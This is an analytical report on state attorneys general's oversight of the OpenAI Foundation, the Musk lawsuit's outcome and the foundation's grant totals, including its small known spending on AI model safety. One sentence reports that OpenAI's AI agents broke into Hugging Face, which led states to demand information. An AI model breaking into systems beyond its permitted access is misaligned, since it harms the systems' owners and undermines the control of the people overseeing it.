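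Delaware's terms provide for similar meetings and advance notice, according to Not For Private Gain. When Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings announced the terms, she called holding OpenAI accountable an "ongoing duty" for both states, the Delaware Department of Justice reported.

### How officials have used their powers

When the restructuring closed, Bonta said his office had won concessions that "ensure charitable assets are used for their intended purpose" (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). His description makes the memorandum sound stronger on grants than it is.

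Since then, Bonta's public actions have been about safety. At the end of September 2026 he called OpenAI and Anthropic "a top priority for our office" (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*). The same week his office served OpenAI with a subpoena over incidents involving its models (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*). In November California sued both the foundation and the company over the safeguards on OpenAI's models, not over grants.

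Other officials have investigated OpenAI or taken it to court. The table lists the main actions that name the foundation or concern its directors.

| Action | Subject | Connection to the foundation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| House Oversight Committee letter, May 2026 | Conflicts of interest, especially Sam Altman's | Asks for directors' conflict policies since 2015 |
| Florida lawsuit, June 2026 | Consumer protection | Defendant |
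| Letter from ten state attorneys general to the SEC | Altman's business dealings before a stock market listing | Concerns one of its directors |
| California lawsuit, November 2026 | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Defendant |

The *OpenAI Report Card* mentions the letter to the SEC and the demands the Federal Trade Commission served on OpenAI in October for documents about safety incidents, privacy and safeguards. A coalition of states including Pennsylvania also pressed OpenAI for information after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office.

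The two lawsuits could affect grants indirectly. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office asks for penalties, and the Florida Attorney General's Office also names the foundation as a defendant. Any penalty the foundation paid would come out of charitable assets. This is awkward for Bonta, California's attorney general, who is responsible for protecting those assets while suing the charity that holds them. He could avoid the problem by seeking money only from the company, although the foundation would still bear part of the cost through its shares.

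Critics have urged the state to look into the charity's money. There is no public sign that Bonta has agreed to the valuation and governance review that EyesOnOpenAI requested in May. According to ArcaMax, the coalition also wrote to him about OpenAI's contract with Cerebras, arguing that a California law on self-dealing by charities' directors applied because two directors owned shares in the chip company. The argument may fail because that law was written for deals that a California charity makes itself, and OpenAI's charity is registered in Delaware.

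### What Musk's lawsuit settled

*Musk v. Altman* was the most serious attempt by a private person to enforce OpenAI's charitable promises. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, nine jurors found that Elon Musk had waited too long to bring his claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the court dismissed both claims. Musk's lawyer said he planned to appeal.

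The jury therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had misused charitable assets or whether a donor like Musk could sue at all. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy argued that Musk had given his money without conditions and so did "not have a charitable trust to enforce" (Michigan Public, 2026). If a court agreed with her, even a donor who sued on time would lose unless the gift came with conditions.

If Musk had won, the judge could have ordered OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion into the nonprofit, about three-quarters of the value of the foundation's stake at the time. The foundation owned about a quarter of the company, so it would indirectly have paid some of this itself. Musk also wanted Altman and Greg Brockman to lose their jobs. The money would not have changed who chose the grants, so the main effect on the foundation could have been a much larger budget under mostly the same directors.

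The verdict does not prevent the states from acting. Musk had three years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, but California's attorney general generally has ten. California was not part of the case. It declined to join because it did not see how Musk's lawsuit served the public interest, according to Reuters' *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025). The state also kept all its rights under the memorandum. Challenging the October 2025 restructuring itself would be harder, because Bonta agreed not to object to it.

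### What limits the supervisors

Bonta began building an AI accountability program in early 2026, while his office was also investigating Musk's company xAI, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). The program could give the state more technical expertise, but there is no sign that it examines grants. The November complaint lists eight of the state's lawyers besides Bonta, which suggests that one case against OpenAI takes a lot of work.

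Delaware hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to review the restructuring. Bankers can estimate whether a charity received a fair price for its assets, but they would be little help in judging whether it rejected a good proposal to study AI deception. The states would need other experts for that every year.

Attorneys general would also need to know what to ask for. They can request records without waiting for the foundation's tax return, but even complete board minutes would omit proposals that staff never recommended. A foundation employee who told the state about those proposals might be more useful than thousands of pages of records.

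California has an economic interest in OpenAI's success. According to the memorandum, the company brings the state thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in economic benefit, and Bonta listed OpenAI's promise to stay in California as one of his achievements. An elected official might hesitate to provoke a large employer, or be satisfied with generous grants to local charities even when research on AI's dangers would do more for the mission.

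### What a stock market listing changes

Until OpenAI lists its shares, the states have more leverage than the memorandum alone gives them. OpenAI would have to tell investors about any serious dispute with an attorney general, and investors dislike uncertainty about who controls a company and what it owes. A dispute could delay the listing or lower the share price.

Bonta's agreement not to object also depended on OpenAI having given him accurate information and left out nothing material. EyesOnOpenAI says evidence from the Musk trial suggests that OpenAI withheld important facts. If Bonta could prove this, he would have grounds to reopen the deal. He may be reluctant, because he would first have to admit that his office had approved it without knowing those facts. But even a credible threat to reopen it could persuade OpenAI to accept new terms.

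The listing could also trigger the 21-day notice if OpenAI changed its charter and materially reduced the rights of the Class N shares. If the charter left those rights unchanged, the listing might not require notice. Where notice was required, California could hire experts at the foundation's expense, and the 21 days would not start until OpenAI had supplied all the required information. The notice would give the state time to object, but the state would still have to persuade a court to stop the change.

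The states could use this leverage to ask for better supervision of the grants. The easiest request would be to extend the clause on experts to cover an annual review of the foundation's giving. They could also ask for notice before the foundation sharply cuts its grant budget, or for a committee of directors who serve only on the nonprofit's board to decide on studies of OpenAI's models. These requests would leave the choice of grants to the foundation, whereas a demand for more money for California or Delaware would replace one outside influence on the grants with another.

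Once the shares are trading, the states will keep their legal powers but have a weaker bargaining position. OpenAI will no longer need to get the listing done, and any attempt to undo the restructuring could hurt pension funds and small investors who had nothing to do with it.

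## What has been pledged, approved and paid, and how much went to safety

Between April and early December 2026, the OpenAI Foundation approved about $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million dollars. In June it was preparing more than $130 million for AI resilience, its program on AI's risks. But the only grant from that program with a known recipient and amount appears to be $17.2 million for detecting disease outbreaks. Nobody outside the foundation can work out how much went to making AI models themselves safer.

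### The totals at each stage

A grantmaker pledges money, then approves it for a recipient, then pays it, and the table shows these stages separately. Later grants fulfill earlier pledges, so adding up the figures would count some money twice.

| Date | Pledged or planned | Approved | Paid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | | | $2.6 million |
| 2024 | | | $7.6 million |
| July 2025 | $50 million for community nonprofits | | |
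| October 2025 | $25 billion for health and AI resilience | | |
| December 2025 | | $40.5 million for 208 community nonprofits | |
| All of 2025 | | About $41 million for more than 200 organizations | Not known |
| March 2026 | At least $1 billion over the next year | | |
| April 2026 | | $100 million for life sciences | |
| May 2026 | $250 million for work on AI's economic effects | | |
| June 2026 | More than $130 million for AI resilience, not yet final | $9.5 million for community nonprofits | |
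| August 2026 | $100 million for health | | |
| October 2026 | | $50 million for 163 community nonprofits | |
| April to early December 2026 | | $1 billion in total | Several hundred million dollars |

The charity spent far more in 2018, the year before OpenAI set up its for-profit business, than it did in 2023 or 2024. Its reported expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*. Much of the 2018 money presumably paid for the nonprofit's own research, so it is not directly comparable with later grants.

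The $1 billion figure probably comes from the foundation itself, by way of The New York Times. Two Chinese news reports carried it on 4 December, three days after the Times story: 格隆汇's *OpenAI基金会据悉持有价值1670亿美元股份 跻身全美最大慈善机构之列* (2026) and an ITHome summary that cites the Times. Both place the figure directly after a statement from a foundation spokesperson. The tax return that the Times obtained can't be the source, because it covers only 2025. Neither report includes a list of the grants, the exact amount paid, or the portion of the $1 billion that the foundation will pay in later years.

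Whether the foundation has kept its March promise depends on what Taylor meant when he wrote that it expected to "invest" at least $1 billion over the next year. The foundation reached that amount more than three months early if approved grants count, but it is still far short if only payments do. If it had paid $400 million by early December, an average of about $50 million a month since April, it would have to pay the other $600 million in under four months, or more than $150 million a month.

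A gap between approvals and payments is normal, since many grants run for several years. In 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation paid out about 71% as much as it approved, and some of that money was for grants from earlier years. A new funder has few old grants to pay, so its payments should fall further below its approvals.

The $25 billion pledge is much harder to track. Shortly after the foundation made it, The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) noted that the foundation had not said how quickly it would give the money away, and it still has not. The $100 million for life sciences and the $130 million for AI resilience together make up 0.9% of the pledge. Counting the $250 million for economic work would raise the figure to 1.9%. The foundation might count it, because Zaremba describes AI's economic effects as part of "the broader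 AI resilience agenda" even though a separate program handles them.

Only one large pledge has a complete public record. OpenAI pledged $50 million to community groups in July 2025, approved 81% of it that December and approved the rest in June 2026, about 11 months after the pledge. It moved faster with the second community fund, choosing all 163 recipients by 1 October 2026.

### Where the 2026 money is going

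The foundation announced about $640 million for specific programs between April and October 2026. The largest part was for jobs and the economy, which Taylor's $25 billion pledge did not mention.

| Program | Announced in 2026 | Share of announced money | Stage when announced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jobs and economic futures | $250 million | 39% | Pledged |
| AI resilience | More than $130 million | 20% | Not yet final |
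| Life sciences and curing diseases | $100 million | 16% | Presented as grants |
| Health commitment of August | $100 million | 16% | Pledged |
| Community nonprofits | $59.5 million | 9% | Approved |

These announcements leave at least $360 million of the $1 billion unexplained. If the foundation has not yet approved any part of the two amounts marked as pledged, the unexplained amount is about $710 million. The foundation's autumn posts on health data, forecasts for farmers and voice technology may account for some of the unexplained money.

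The program names only roughly indicate what the grants fund. One recipient of the last $9.5 million for community nonprofits was Every Cure, which looks for new uses for existing drugs and would fit just as well under life sciences. Another was Dollar For, which the OpenAI Foundation described in June as helping low-income patients get hospital bills forgiven.

### The one AI resilience grant with a known amount

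Taylor's March plan for AI resilience covered children, biosecurity and AI model safety. By June, Zaremba had added cybersecurity. The table shows what he wants to fund in each area and the grants that are public.

| Area | What the program plans to fund | Known recipient and amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biosecurity | Early detection of outbreaks, protective equipment, cleaner indoor air, medical treatments | SecureBio, $17.2 million |
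| Cybersecurity | Defenses for important organizations that cannot afford their own | None |
| AI model safety | Independent evaluators, ways to verify that deployed models are safe, alignment research | None |
| AI's effects on young people | Independent research to guide families, schools and product standards | None |

SecureBio is a nonprofit that monitors for new pathogens and evaluates AI models for biological risks. The foundation's grant pays for the pathogen monitoring. It will let SecureBio expand its monitoring system and get results much sooner, which should make a new disease less likely to spread widely before anyone notices.

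If the SecureBio grant is part of the $130 million, it is about 13% of that sum, and the other $113 million has no known recipient. Going by the announcements alone, AI model safety could have received anything from nothing to $113 million, or 11% of all the money the foundation approved. It could have received more if some of the unexplained $360 million also went to it.

Zaremba wrote in June that the OpenAI Foundation would share its first AI resilience grants "publicly soon". On 1 October the foundation's home page still linked to his June article as the program's latest news. The foundation was still looking for the model safety team's first grantmaker in the autumn, so that team probably had the least to announce.

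In 2024 the nonprofit gave Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and Harvard a total of about $2 million for research on controlling very capable AI, and another $1 million to an AI safety fund. Those four grants made up 39% of its giving that year. In 2025, the year the nonprofit became rich, the community grants took up nearly all of the $41 million it gave, leaving about half a million dollars for everything else. Its spending on model safety therefore fell by at least four-fifths.

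It has probably risen again since then. Even if only $30 million of the 2026 money went to model safety, that would be ten times the 2024 amount, though just 3% of the year's approvals. The amount would matter more to researchers who need funding, but the percentage is a better indication of the board's priorities.

### Safety money from the company

The company also funds outside safety work, and news reports often call both the company and the foundation "OpenAI". None of the money in this table counts toward the foundation's pledges.

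| Recipient | Amount | Form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Alignment Project | $7.5 million | Grant |
| 14 policy projects | $1 million, plus up to $1 million in credits for OpenAI's models | Grants and credits |
| Researchers on AI and mental health | Up to $2 million | Grants |
| Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity startup | Part of a $15 million funding round that OpenAI led | Investment |

The Alignment Project is an international fund, set up by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. It had £27 million when it announced its first 60 awards. OpenAI, the company, granted it $7.5 million, which is more than any known grant the foundation has made for model safety. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains the grant by saying that no single organization can make AGI safe.

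The 14 policy projects concern "economic opportunity and societal resilience", Semafor reported. Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used to make bioweapons* describes what appears to be one of them, a Nuclear Threat Initiative plan for countries to share warnings about biological threats from AI. On average, each project gets only about $71,000 in cash. The credits also tie part of the company's support to its own products, unlike the foundation's community grants.

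Red Queen Bio wants to design medical countermeasures before new threats appear, according to TechInformed. OpenAI could profit from its investment in the company. A public early warning network like SecureBio's has fewer paying customers, so it is a better use of charitable money.

### Whether the charity pays the company's bills

Critics say the foundation has paid for things the company should have funded, and their main example is RAISE US, the nonprofit for American workers that the foundation joined as a founding partner. OpenAI's competitors appeared to pay with money from their businesses. Not For Private Gain, which raised the concern, does not say how much the foundation gave.

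Whether the foundation or the company makes a grant affects how much OpenAI's other investors pay. Suppose RAISE US wanted $10 million from OpenAI. If the foundation paid, it would bear the whole cost. If the company paid, the foundation would bear about $2.2 million through its roughly 22% of the shares, and Microsoft, employees and other investors would bear the remaining $7.8 million (ignoring tax).

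The behavior of OpenAI's competitors suggests that the company might have funded RAISE US itself if it had no charity to turn to. But the foundation has a $250 million program on jobs and the economy, and any funder with such a program might have supported RAISE US. The company also sometimes spends its own money on much the same subject through its policy grants. There is no public rule for deciding whether the company or the foundation should pay.

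An older grant may be a better example. In 2024, OpenAI's nonprofit gave Meridian Prime $1 million for an "AI Safety Fund". The Meridian Institute was the first manager of a fund of that name, a research fund of more than $10 million that leading AI developers and several philanthropic partners set up in late 2023. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists OpenAI as a supporter of the fund alongside the forum's other founding members, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

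The matching names strongly suggest that this was the same fund, though the tax return does not confirm it. If so, the charity paid at least part of OpenAI's contribution to an AI industry project. The money still went to safety research, so the public lost nothing if the company would have refused to pay. If the company would have paid anyway, the charity lost $1 million, about an eighth of its grants that year, that it could have given to something else.

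The same question applies less strongly to the SecureBio grant. SecureBio's staff got to know Zaremba while he still worked for the company, so the company might conceivably have funded some of the work. But it seems unlikely that the company would have paid $17.2 million, more than twice its grant to The Alignment Project, for a system that mainly protects the general public.

### How the record fits the three views

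The foundation approved about 24 times as much money in eight months of 2026 as in all of 2025, mainly because it had hired people to give the money away. The value of its ordinary shares rose by only about a third between the end of 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI's leaders argue that a charity closely tied to a successful company will have more to give. The increase in approvals fits that prediction, but a foundation with a separate board could also have hired people to give its money away.

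The foundation's giving is also less tied to OpenAI's products than critics might have expected. Its 2026 community grants are unrestricted, and it says applicants described a range of AI products they already use. The foundation is not known to have met the defenders' hardest test, which was to pay for safety tests that could delay or embarrass OpenAI.

None of the known grants pays for an evaluation of OpenAI's models, a campaign for a stricter AI law or an investigation into harm to ChatGPT's users. This fits the critics' prediction that a board shared by the foundation and the company will avoid grants that threaten the company. But the foundation has not named the recipients of most of its AI resilience money, and some of them could be doing this kind of work. The clearest grant to a critic went to PICO California, a member of the critics' coalition, which received $450,000, or about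 1% of the first community grants.

Among the known recipients, SecureBio comes closest to being an independent evaluator. Its AI division tests models from many companies, including OpenAI, sometimes before their release. SecureBio wrote that it had made clear the grant would not influence what it says about OpenAI's models, and that the foundation was "fully aligned with that principle". The money goes to a different division, which should help keep the evaluations independent.

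Even so, SecureBio will probably want another grant when the $17.2 million runs out. It also depends on AI companies for access to unreleased models, so it had a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI even before the grant. The grant shows that the foundation will fund an organization that evaluates OpenAI, but not that it will fund the evaluations themselves. A second grant after SecureBio published a damaging assessment of an OpenAI model would be much better evidence of the foundation's independence.

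Not For Private Gain is concerned that grants will distract the foundation from overseeing the company. The foundation has given figures for most of its grant programs but has never said what it spends on oversight, so the grant record cannot show whether spending on one has displaced spending on the other. Zaremba's view of his job is more revealing. He told Heath (2026), in *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*, that "there is no way to align fire" and that "we need to be resilient to the outcomes."

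Heath took the word "resilience" to imply that AI's advance is inevitable and that society can only withstand it. Most charities could reasonably take that position, but the OpenAI Foundation can hold back the models of one of the world's leading AI developers. Zaremba may have been describing only the part of the problem that grants can address, since he also wrote that technical alignment remains "central to our work". He gave Heath the example of lost jobs, which even the safest model would not prevent.

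### Whether the foundation is too slow

The foundation's defenders can fairly say that a new grantmaker needs time. It had no full-time staff until March 2026, and hurried grants could waste money or even do harm, for instance if a biosecurity grant went to a careless laboratory and made an accident more likely. Approving $1 billion in roughly the first eight months after hiring a team is fast by most standards, though it is only about 0.5% of the value of the foundation's shares, far below the roughly 5% that a private foundation must pay out each year.

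Critics such as Not For Private Gain answer that OpenAI's leaders expect AGI very soon. This argument implies that the foundation should plan to spend nearly everything within a few years. Even paying the promised $25 billion over two years, or $12.5 billion a year, would require selling about 6.6% of its shares annually at their March value.

A simple example illustrates the two sides' disagreement. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that it becomes too late for safety research to make a difference. Money the foundation holds for a year then has an 80% chance of arriving in time, so it has to grow by 25% to make up for the wait. Money held for five years has a 33% chance of arriving in time and would have to triple.

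OpenAI's shares have grown in value faster than that. The foundation's holding gained 46% in the five months after the restructuring. Someone who expected such growth to continue could defend waiting even if time is short. But OpenAI's value would probably rise fastest if AI were advancing quickly, which would also leave less time for safety research.

The foundation could spend ten times as much as it does now and still keep about 95% of its shares, so it doesn't have to choose between holding them and funding safety. A shortage of staff and good projects explains its pace of spending better than a desire to wait does. That explanation is convincing for a new field such as AI's effects on children, where much of the research hasn't begun.

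This argument is less convincing for AI model safety, where other funders already have reviewers and applicants. The AI Safety Fund chose its latest recipients from more than 100 proposals. The foundation could have matched the full £27 million in The Alignment Project and let UK AISI and its partners pick the researchers. That would have cost roughly $36 million, less than 4% of what the foundation approved in 2026. It has funded journalism this way, by giving money to the American Journalism Project, which supports a network of local newsrooms.

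The foundation can move quickly when it has an experienced grantmaker, as its first life sciences grants showed. Half a year after those grants, it was still advertising for someone to handle model safety.
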